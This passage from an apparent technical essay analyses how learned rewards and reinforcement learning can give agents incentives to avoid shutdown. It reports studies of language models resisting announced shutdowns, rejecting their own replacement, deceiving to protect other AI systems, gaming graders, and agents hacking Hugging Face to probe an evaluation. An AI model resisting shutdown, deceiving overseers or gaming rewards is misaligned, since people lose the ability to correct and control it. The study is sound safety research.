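The agent is so sensitive to the mistake because some states in the environment have a high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, while others have a low reward but a high value and the agent can visit them as often as it likes. Many tasks are plausibly like this, since an agent can finish a project only once but can hold money, access or computing power for as long as it wants. These resources also help with many different goals, so people who compare fragments from unrelated tasks may favour the same means in all of them. The algorithm would then reward the agent directly for convergent instrumental goals.

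The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work. They think real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. Their evidence from larger environments is a set of individual cases. In an earlier study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward for *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed to the top of a ladder leading to a key and stayed there. A video of the agent shows a high learned reward as it climbs.

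They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A good therapist asks patients to resist their compulsions for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the learned reward function rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the system gets the most reward by repeating the short exercise and never curing anyone.

In their last case, people want the agent to shut down, so they prefer fragments that bring it closer to shutting down. If the learned reward function gives reward for those steps and the agent can repeat them, it has a reason to stay on. Marklund and colleagues describe this as self-preservation becoming an end in itself. In the terms used here, staying on is still a means, because the agent does it to keep collecting the mistaken reward. This happens only if the reward for shutting down is small or comes only once. If the agent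 kept receiving enough reward after shutdown, it would shut down.

### Adding the value of the last state

One remedy is to change the model of how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score a fragment by its summed reward plus the value that the person assigns to its last state:

S = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T).

The algorithm fits r and V together and then gives the agent only r. V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, and it doesn't have to be correct.

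They illustrate this with a robot that should reach some treasure quickly and loses 1 for every step. One fragment takes two steps towards the treasure, and another takes one step left, away from it. Summed reward favours the shorter fragment, −1 against −2, but most people would choose the one that moves towards the treasure. Someone who believed that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right might choose the step to the left. They all want the same thing and differ only in their beliefs about the grid, and those beliefs belong in V.

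The separation works because some comparisons isolate the reward. If two fragments end in the same state, its value cancels, so any preference between them must come from rewards along the way. In the four-endings example, people could compare two fragments that end at A, one of which includes a longer wait at the hub. If they see no benefit in the extra waiting, their comparisons give the algorithm no evidence for rewarding it.

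Marklund and Van Roy prove that this kind of model recovers a reward that matches the person's preferences over whole futures if some reward function expresses those preferences and the person judges each fragment by imagining how it would continue. They tested the method on simulated choices between short fragments in a five-by-five grid. One simulated person had correct beliefs, and the other believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and reappear on the opposite side. After roughly 15,000 comparisons, the typical error in the learned reward was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method recovered the same reward from both simulated people.

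One paper compares three ways of scoring a fragment, including the sum of its advantages. It examines which combinations of a human's way of choosing and a fitting method recover the right reward from unlimited data.

| How people actually choose | Fitted with summed reward | Fitted with summed advantage | Fitted with summed reward plus last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
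| By summed advantage | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| By summed reward plus last value | No | No | Yes |

The method in the last column is never worse than the others, but its success in the simulation depended on people choosing exactly as the model assumes. Learning also slowed when the values were large compared with the rewards, which is likely in long tasks with a distant goal. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating ends from means perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example a slight error is enough to cause the problem.

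### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Even if an algorithm interprets people's choices correctly, several reward functions may fit the data equally well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent that should water tomatoes in a small grid world. The true reward function rewards the agent for watering a tomato, which happens the first time the agent enters the tomato's square. In many of the 1,800 comparisons given to an RLHF method, the preferred fragment of behavior had more visits to tomato squares, and the method learned to reward every visit. The paper describes this as confusing an instrumental goal with a terminal one, but the choices also fit both reward functions.

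Skalse and colleagues ask how much about a reward function remains unknown even with unlimited data. They treat each type of data as a function of the reward. If two reward functions would produce identical data, no algorithm can tell them apart from that data. This ambiguity is harmless if both have the same optimal policies, because the agent then behaves the same way whichever one the algorithm picks.

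In a fixed environment, most types of data pass this test. Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational expert, for instance, cannot be used to distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping or by what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but not their average. Neither change affects optimal behaviour, so neither creates or removes an incentive to avoid shutdown.

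Noiseless comparisons are an exception. Suppose the corridor agent may have an accident on arriving at the target, as in the example where requests work as warnings. An accident subtracts 20 from the reward, and its chance is 10% after a request and 0 otherwise. The agent then accepts requests. If an accident subtracted only 2, the agent would refuse them, because refusing would earn 0.81 and accepting 0.45. But both rewards rank a safe arrival first, shutdown second and an accident last, so people who always chose the better fragment would make the same choices under either reward.

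If human errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, their frequency shows how much worse the accident is than shutdown. People would choose the accident over shutdown more than a quarter of the time if its penalty were 2, and practically never if it were 20. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise in people's choices, and that real people are unlikely to fit any of these models perfectly.

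### Using the reward in a new environment

An ambiguity in the reward that is harmless in training can matter a great deal in other environments. Suppose an expert demonstrates the corridor task in a training environment where shutdown requests cannot be refused and the button that should disable them is not connected. A request ends half of the walks whatever the expert does, so the demonstrations depend only on the average of the reward for arriving and the reward for shutting down.

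In the new environment, the button works. The table compares four reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well, with γ = 0.9.

| Reward for arriving | Reward for shutting down | Go direct (training and new environment) | Press the button first (training) | Press the button first (new environment) | Optimal in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.81 | Press the button |
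| 3 | −2 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 2.43 | Press the button |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.405 | Go direct |
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0 | Go direct |

During training, all four agents behave identically and have no use for the button. In the new environment, two of them press it to disable shutdown requests. The designers could not tell which kind of agent they have from any number of demonstrations in the old environment.

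Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, one can choose any expected rewards for the agent's actions and find a reward function that produces them and still fits the training data. This holds for every type of data that can be calculated from Q, including demonstrations by optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts. The proof assumes that rewards may depend on the next state. Making rewards depend only on states would not help in this corridor, because the demonstrations would still depend only on the average.

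Comparisons between fragments of behavior are better for distinguishing the reward for reaching the target from the reward for shutdown, because people can compare a walk that ends at the target with one that ends in shutdown. But people can compare only what happens in training. If no agent can refuse a request during training, no fragment includes a refusal, and the learned reward for refusing depends on how the algorithm extrapolates.

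| What the data may leave open | In the same environment | In a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying all rewards by a positive number | No effect on incentives | No effect on incentives |
| Potential shaping | No effect | No effect if γ stays the same |
| Moving reward between the possible results of an action | No effect | Can create, remove or reverse the incentive |
| Rewards for events that cannot happen in training | No effect | Can matter once those events are possible |
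| The sizes of rewards, when only their order is known | Can matter if chance is involved | Can matter if chance is involved |

### Small average errors and large losses

Developers usually judge a learned reward by its average error on examples held out from training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, meaning that the agent loses little true reward compared with an optimal policy. But for any fixed error above zero, regret can still be high under some realistic distributions of training data. Similar problems remain if developers penalise the agent for moving too far from a reference policy, as they commonly do in RLHF.

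In the hoarding example, suppose one in 1,000 states in the data shows an agent holding the means, and the learned reward is 0.05 too high there and correct everywhere else. The average error is only 0.00005, but an agent with γ = 0.99 still hoards forever and loses all of the true reward, because optimisation leads it to the one state where the reward is wrong. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports a related failure in experiments, where some learned rewards seem to work for the policy trained alongside them but cannot train a new policy from scratch.

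There appears to be no general theorem on whether learned rewards typically give an agent convergent instrumental goals, a question posed in Skalse's agenda. The existing theorems show that standard methods can produce such rewards and that the data may not rule them out. A theorem about how often this happens would have to describe which reward an algorithm selects when several fit the data equally well. Skalse and colleagues expect this choice to determine most of the result for environments with very different states.

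### Single answers and long tasks

RLHF is best known for training language models, where people usually compare two answers to the same question. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how developers first train a model to follow instructions, then train a second language model to predict which answers people prefer, and finally use the second model's scores as the reward for the first.

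If each answer is a complete task, it matters little whether people judge it by its immediate quality or by its prospects, because the agent cannot collect the score again by waiting and no later reward depends on its staying switched on. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, the summed-reward and regret models of human choice make the same predictions if two fragments start in the same state, involve no chance and both end the task. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the predominant RLHF method for language models can be derived from either model.

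The difference also matters when an agent acts over many steps. People cannot compare whole projects that last for weeks, so they judge parts of them instead. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a reward function learned from people's choices between fragments of limited length. If people approve of a fragment because the agent obtains a password or a larger budget in it, and developers then give the agent the learned reward at every step, the agent may have a reason to keep acquiring such things after it has enough for the task.

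Developers can avoid this by rewarding only the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. This doesn't reward the means, but an optimal agent still has the ordinary instrumental reason to stay on until it finishes. The early evidence is mixed on whether training on such rewards gives a language model this motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesises that rewarding outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking. However, in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) found that instrumental behaviour rose early in training and then fell below its starting rate.

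## Whether training on such rewards produces systems that seek power

The theorems on optimal policies describe the behaviour that earns the most reward in a given environment, but a trained system need not behave that way. Training may never find that behaviour, or it may produce habits that earn just as much reward during training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. To predict what a system will do, we also need to know how the reward shapes its behaviour during training.

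### What the reward does during training

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods. In the simplest version, the system takes an action a in state s, and the algorithm then changes the system's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s),

where G is the return that followed, π(a | s) is the probability the system gave to that action, and α is a small step size. Actions followed by a high return become more probable. The return only sets the size of the change, and nothing in the formula requires the system to have any idea of reward, let alone to want it.

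Turner, who had proved the theorems on optimal policies with colleagues, argued from this in 2022 that reward shapes a system's behaviour and need not become its goal. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is handling rubbish when the reward arrives, so training strengthens the computations it used to do that. The robot may later work out that pressing the button causes these changes, but its training has given it no motive to press the button itself.

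The corridor example shows how this affects predictions about shutdown. Suppose again that the agent cannot refuse a request, so that disabling requests first earns 0.81 and going direct earns 0.45. If the agent takes the detour with probability q, and one parameter sets the log-odds of doing so, the average push towards the detour is proportional to

q(1 − q) × (0.81 − 0.45).

The push is 0.09 at q = 0.5, 250 times smaller at q = 0.001, and zero at q = 0. An agent that never tries the button therefore keeps walking straight to the target, even though its reward function makes the detour optimal.

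The main reply to Turner is that enough training will produce an agent that presses the button. The formula supports this, because training pushes the agent towards pressing it whenever q is above 0. Turner answers that training selects equally for reward and for whatever accompanies reward during training. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet few people make that their aim.

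Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had raised a related objection in an online exchange with Turner. Turner had defended the study of optimal policies partly because some learning algorithms provably converge to them. Ngo replied that such proofs do not cover the large neural networks in practical systems, and that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computation. He added that the goals networks learn may be distributed very differently from reward functions. If networks easily learn rules of conduct but rarely learn to plan towards outcomes, training on almost any reward would give systems that score well and have no convergent instrumental goals. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that dismissing the point had been a serious error. He still thinks the theorems are informative about a system that plans with its own utility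 function.

Language models complicate the dispute because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen them. Turner has acknowledged overlooking this in 2022 and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then.

There is some evidence that training on such rewards produces systems that seek power. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes tests on successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run without safety training. Researchers fine-tuned each version on synthetic documents to make it believe that the grader rewarded behavior that conflicted with what users or developers wanted. The models often did what they believed the grader rewarded, and did so more often as training went on. METR's *Brief independent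 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face mainly to understand how an evaluation scored them.

A model that sides with a grader will not necessarily resist shutdown. If it pursues only the grade for its current answer, it resembles a myopic agent, which gains nothing from later steps. It would have a reason to avoid being shut down if it also pursued grades for later work.

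### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, derive a prediction about shutdown by assuming only that the agent learns some goal, which need not be its training reward. They represent this goal as a reward function. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the trained agent acts optimally in each state it visited during training.

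Very different goals can fit the same training. In the video game *CoinRun*, developers trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far end, so the agent could have learned either to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or do something else. The rewards of states that never occurred in training don't affect whether a goal fits the training data, so rearranging them keeps the goal in the set of goals that fit. The swap described earlier is one such rearrangement. It exchanges the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting. A patient agent that preferred shutdown no longer does after the swap, because in their model it collects the shutdown state's reward only once. If the agent can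 reach and keep revisiting n states, goals that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to 1, a share of at least n/(n + 1).

Suppose an agent trained elsewhere meets the four-endings example for the first time. It can stay permanently at A, B or C, so n is 3 and the share is at least 3/4. The agent is patient enough for a swap if its discounted number of visits to the state that receives the shutdown state's reward exceeds 1. For A, counting a visit at the first step as 1, this number is

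γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ),

which is above 1 when γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0.9 it is 9.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Training selects the learned goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high enough for repeated visits to matter.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it visited in training, and the shutdown state is itself new.

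The last assumption excludes a system that practised shutting down during training. The first assumption is the most doubtful, and Ngo's objection applies to it. Even in *CoinRun*, the agent continued its earlier behaviour in new levels, which random rewards for unfamiliar states would not produce. A model that has learned to stop when asked might do so just as consistently in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar have shown that good behaviour in training does not rule out shutdown avoidance. We need experiments on how networks generalise to find out how likely it is.

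### Continuing past an announced shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad's 2026 account of the study, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

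Explicit instructions reduced this sharply. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that the models should comply even at the expense of the task, but it fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction. Thorstad notes that the remaining problem was therefore mostly with one model, in one task where continuing did no significant harm.

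In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined why the behaviour occurred in a similar test. They used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if its next action was the request that would trigger the shutdown. Saving its work first counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

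| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown announced midway, with no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| The prompt warns that a shutdown message may come and requires compliance | 84% |
| The prompt puts shutdown above all other instructions and explains how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown also means that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown announced only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

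The clarified instructions also removed the behaviour in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. Observing no failures in 1,000 runs is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

Gemini's written reasoning suggested confusion. In a third of the failures in runs without a warning, the reasoning included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. There were fewer failures in runs with a warning, but 89% of them included this doubt. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the results better than a survival drive does.

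A reader objected that instrumental convergence predicts that a model will prevent a shutdown in order to finish a task. A model may follow that reasoning and still give more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing the narrow claim that a model resists a shutdown that would stop its assigned task from the general claim that reinforcement learning makes a model preserve itself whatever the task. He thought instruction-following and the narrow claim were enough to explain the data.

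The corridor example partly supports the reader, because its agent also has no survival drive and is indifferent to shutdown once it has collected its single reward. We should therefore expect a model that resists shutdown only as a means to another goal to comply fully once the maths is finished. Such compliance is evidence against a strong wish to survive for its own sake, as is compliance under threat of replacement.

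Neither study varied how the models were trained, so neither can show that reward caused the behaviour. A model that had only learned to imitate conscientious people might also try to finish its work.

### Tests on models from 2026

A model may also keep working after a shutdown request because it doubts that the request is genuine. To separate such doubt from resistance, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming work and let the model check a digital signature before deciding whether to stop. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each, or 63,000 tests in all. They also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures, and planted fake requests in files and data that the models read while working. The table gives their results on Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of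 command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
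| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

For some models, much of the apparent resistance seems to be caution about who is asking. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests and none of the signed ones, and it almost never stopped for a fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks very compliant in the first two columns, but it also stopped for most of the fakes.

In recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed the signature, so doubt does not explain every case. These cases made up under 1% of all tests on those sessions. In about a quarter of the failures on those sessions, the model wrote that the task came first. Another 18.5% look like plain mistakes, since the model agreed to stop and then chose the action for postponing. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons do not establish its motive.

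An agent that expects a bonus for finishing has more to lose from a shutdown near the end. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, failures to stop rose from 0.3% early in the recorded work to 1.2% late in it. On Terminal-Bench 2, they peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%, so the pattern is not general. Some models gave being nearly finished as their reason for continuing. Kimi K3, for example, verified one shutdown but postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished fix.

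The tests measure only how a model responds after a request arrives. A model that persuaded its operator not to send one would score as fully compliant, and so would the corridor agent that presses the button first. The tests also cover only goals supplied in the prompt, so they cannot reveal goals that a model acquired in training.

The OECD incident summary *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) describes experiments in which models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception to prevent other AI systems from being shut down, though they had not been told to protect them. The goal of finishing a task explains this behaviour poorly, because protecting another system does not serve that goal unless the system helps with the task. Imitation of human loyalty, or of stories about AI, is at least as plausible a cause.

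### Comparing models with more and less reward training

To show that reward training causes power-seeking, researchers have to compare models that differ in little else. Perez and colleagues made an early attempt with questionnaires. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that they found a stronger stated preference for avoiding shutdown in models with more RLHF training. But RLHF directly trains what a model says about itself, so its answers can change without a change in what it would do.

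The distortion can also go the other way. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* that safety training can teach a model to deny motives it still acts on. They therefore looked for inconsistent decisions. A model reads the test scores of an installed AI system and of a slightly better replacement, and decides whether to upgrade. It decides twice from the same scores, once in the role of the installed system and once in the role of the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it rejects the upgrade as the installed system and recommends it as the replacement.

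Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40%. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning. A low rate is not always a sign of good judgement. In a further test with real benchmark scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with worse results.

He et al. (2025) asked whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Two of the models that Migliarini et al. tested bear on this question because they share a base model. Qwen3-30B-Instruct had a rate of 76.6%, while the "Thinking" version, which received reinforcement learning for reasoning, had a rate of 33.2%. The additional training appears to have reduced the bias.

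The reasoning itself may account for the difference, though. When Migliarini and colleagues switched off reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B, its rate rose from 41.6% to 85.6%, a gap of about the same size with no change in training.

The rate also depends on the prompt. An instruction to accept replacement lowered it from 76.6% to 32.1% in the Instruct model, and from 33.2% to 3.2% in the Thinking model. Telling the Thinking model that it was in an evaluation lowered its rate to 19.7%. Part of the effect may be role-play, since the test assigns the model a role with an interest in the outcome.

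Alparslan and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of reward. They followed one model, OLMo-3, through training in which an automatic check of each answer determined the reward. Before this stage, the model showed instrumental behaviour in 25.0% of cases. The rate rose to 46.1% near step 200 and had fallen to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a version with 32 billion parameters, the rate was 35.5% at the start and 22.4% at the end.

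This design removes the differences between models that weaken the other comparisons, but the result depends on when in training the model is tested. Instrumental behaviour was almost double its starting level at step 200, but half its starting level in the last version. The final drop is also limited reassurance, because rewards for single answers give a model little incentive to resist shutdown. That incentive should be strongest after training on long tasks that a shutdown would interrupt, but none of these experiments compares models trained on long tasks with models trained on short ones.

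## What a translation has to change

Experiments have not settled how often reward training makes a system resist shutdown. Designers who do not want to depend on the answer can try to change the reward so that the agent no longer gets more reward by resisting. They first have to rule out the many changes that would leave the agent's behaviour the same.

### Changes that make no difference

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping, the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The number Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted additions are

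(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and every later potential cancels in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every path from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount.

Suppose the designers of the corridor try to deter the agent by giving the button a potential of −5. They give the start a potential of 0.3 and every other state 0. Moving to the button now adds 0.9 × (−5) − 0.3 = −4.8 to the reward, but leaving it adds 5 one step later, which is 4.5 after discounting. The detour therefore loses only 0.3 overall, the same as the other two courses of action.

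| Course of action | Original return | Return after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Go direct and refuse any request | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Press the button first, then go | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Go direct and accept any request | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The gaps of 0.09 and 0.36 between the rows are unchanged, so the agent still refuses, and still prefers the detour to complying.

The cancellation can fail at shutdown. If the shutdown state has a potential of 1, entering it from a state with potential 0 adds 0.9 to the reward. Each step the agent then spends switched off adds 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and these losses have a discounted total of −0.9, which cancels the gain. If the designers stop counting reward at shutdown, the losses are never counted and the agent gets a bonus of 0.9 for shutting down. Skalse and colleagues therefore require the potential to be 0 in terminal states.

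Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse for rewards that designers add to an existing one. If the added reward is not potential shaping, it makes the agent behave suboptimally for some environment and some original reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a change to the reward shifts the return of every path from a given state by the same constant only if the change is potential shaping.

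In a fixed environment, S′-redistribution, which came up earlier as an ambiguity in learned rewards, also leaves the agent's optimal policy unchanged. It moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose the corridor agent cannot refuse requests. The designers could give a reward of 0.5 if the direct walk ends in shutdown and cut the reward for arriving that way from 1 to 0.5. The agent would no longer care how the direct walk ended, but the walk would still be worth 0.45 and the detour 0.81, so the agent would still press the button.

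Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. A translation must therefore go beyond these three transformations and change which policies the agent prefers.

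A translation has to change which policy is best, not just how the others rank. If the agent can refuse shutdown requests and the designers give it a reward of 0.9 for each shutdown it accepts, complying earns 0.855 and overtakes the detour, but refusing still earns 0.9 and remains optimal.

Designers cannot add the same useful correction to every reward function without disturbing some tasks. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that an added reward preserves the optimal policies for every possible original reward only if all policies are optimal under the added reward alone. A correction that meets this condition gives the agent no reason to leave the button alone.

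In any single environment, a suitable reward is easy to find in principle. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any policy that picks one action in each state is optimal under some reward function. The designers could reward the agent for each action they want it to take. But they would then have to know the right action in every state, and designers usually write a reward because they don't know this.

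### Why a translation has to reverse some preferences

A designer might hope to turn a few of the agent's preferences into ties and leave the rest unchanged. Then a policy that did better than another under the new reward could never do worse under the old one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls two reward functions with this property unhackable. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

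Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot and the owner never have opposite preferences about which rooms to clean.

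This second reward works only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weight on each state and action is the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. These weights are the coordinates of a point that represents the policy, and a reward function ranks the points by how far they lie in one direction. The points for the randomised policies fill a solid region, and inside a solid region two different directions always rank some pair of points differently.

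In the corridor example, a tie leads to a reversal. Suppose the designers subtract 0.4 from the agent's reward at the button, so that the detour earns 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45, the same as complying. Among the three original policies, one preference has become a tie and none has reversed. But the agent could also take the direct route and refuse half of the requests, which earns 0.675 under both reward functions. This policy is worse than the detour under the original reward function but better under the new one.

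A translated reward cannot be constant, because a constant reward specifies no task, and it cannot rank all policies as the original does. So for some pair of policies, the one that scores higher under the translated reward scores lower under the original. Designers want some of these reversals, since they want complying to score higher than the detour. If they change only the reward for shutting down, every reversal involves at least one policy under which the agent sometimes shuts down. But the theorem does not show which pairs of policies are reversed, and it puts no limit on how bad the unwanted reversals might be.

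The result is different if the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function then has a suitable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. In the corridor, the three policies that go direct and refuse all, half or none of the requests have visit counts on one line. Any reward function ranks these policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equal, so no such partner exists for this set.

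The impossibility result does not apply if the agent can use only deterministic policies, because a finite MDP has finitely many of them. It still applies if the agent is limited to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that randomise only a little, because each of these sets contains an open set of policies. It therefore usually applies to a system that explores during training, since exploration involves some randomness.

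Skalse and colleagues call their definition strict, arguably too strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never find those policies. Their example of a harmless reversal is a dishwashing robot that could solve climate change instead of washing dishes and earn a low reward for its task. The theorem is therefore a reason to measure how much performance a translation loses, and where, but it doesn't prove that every translation loses a lot.

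### Instructions that no single reward expresses

Another obstacle is that an ordinary reward function scores what happens, while power is about what an agent could do. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to go back, but it must never lose the ability to. They call such tasks modal, and define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities.

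In any one environment, some ordinary reward function provably ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does. But if the modal reward really depends on the transition probabilities, no single ordinary reward function does this in every environment.

In the four-endings example, designers might penalize the agent for entering the hub because the hub's POWER is 3/4 for a patient agent. If someone blocks the ways to B and C, the hub's POWER falls to 1/2, the same as at shutdown, but the penalty stays the same. A penalty for stepping on the corridor's button has the same defect. If someone moves the button to another square, the agent still incurs the penalty on the old square, which is now harmless, and can disable requests without penalty.

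A penalty on power must therefore be computed from the environment. Doing this by hand would mean listing every state from which the agent can or cannot do something. Skalse and Abate think this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, because an agent should be able to learn in an unknown environment. They object to fixed reward functions, and note that specialised algorithms already solve some modal tasks. They add that an agent trained in simulation on a modal task, such as avoiding states from which it could quickly reach danger, may be safer in the real world than one trained only to avoid danger, because the simulation may underestimate the risk.

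Designers may also want shutdown to have strict priority, so that the agent considers its task only when choosing between policies that do equally well on shutdown. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function ranks all policies this way, except in degenerate cases such as two objectives that always agree. A single reward can combine objectives only as a weighted sum, which always trades one for the other at some rate.

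In a small, known environment, a large enough weight still produces the same optimal policy. The weight needed depends on how much the target is worth. If the agent cannot refuse, a penalty of just over 0.4 at the button is enough to stop the detour when the target is worth 1, but the penalty has to be over 40 when the target is worth 100.

### Paying the agent to accept shutdown

The most obvious translation compensates the agent for what it loses. Suppose the designers of the corridor pay b whenever the agent accepts a shutdown. Going direct and accepting requests is then worth

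0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × b = 0.45(1 + b).

If the agent cannot refuse, this beats the detour's 0.81 only when b is above 0.8. When b is above 1, the agent prefers being shut down to reaching the target, so it has a reason to provoke a shutdown request, for instance by misbehaving. The last column of the table assumes that the agent can guarantee a request by taking one extra step.

| Bonus b | Go direct and refuse | Press the button first | Go direct and accept | Provoke a request |
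|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

If the agent can refuse, it refuses when the bonus b is below 1, is indifferent when b is exactly 1, and complies when b is above 1. Above 1, it would also rather receive a request than not, but the extra step keeps it from provoking one until b exceeds 1.25.

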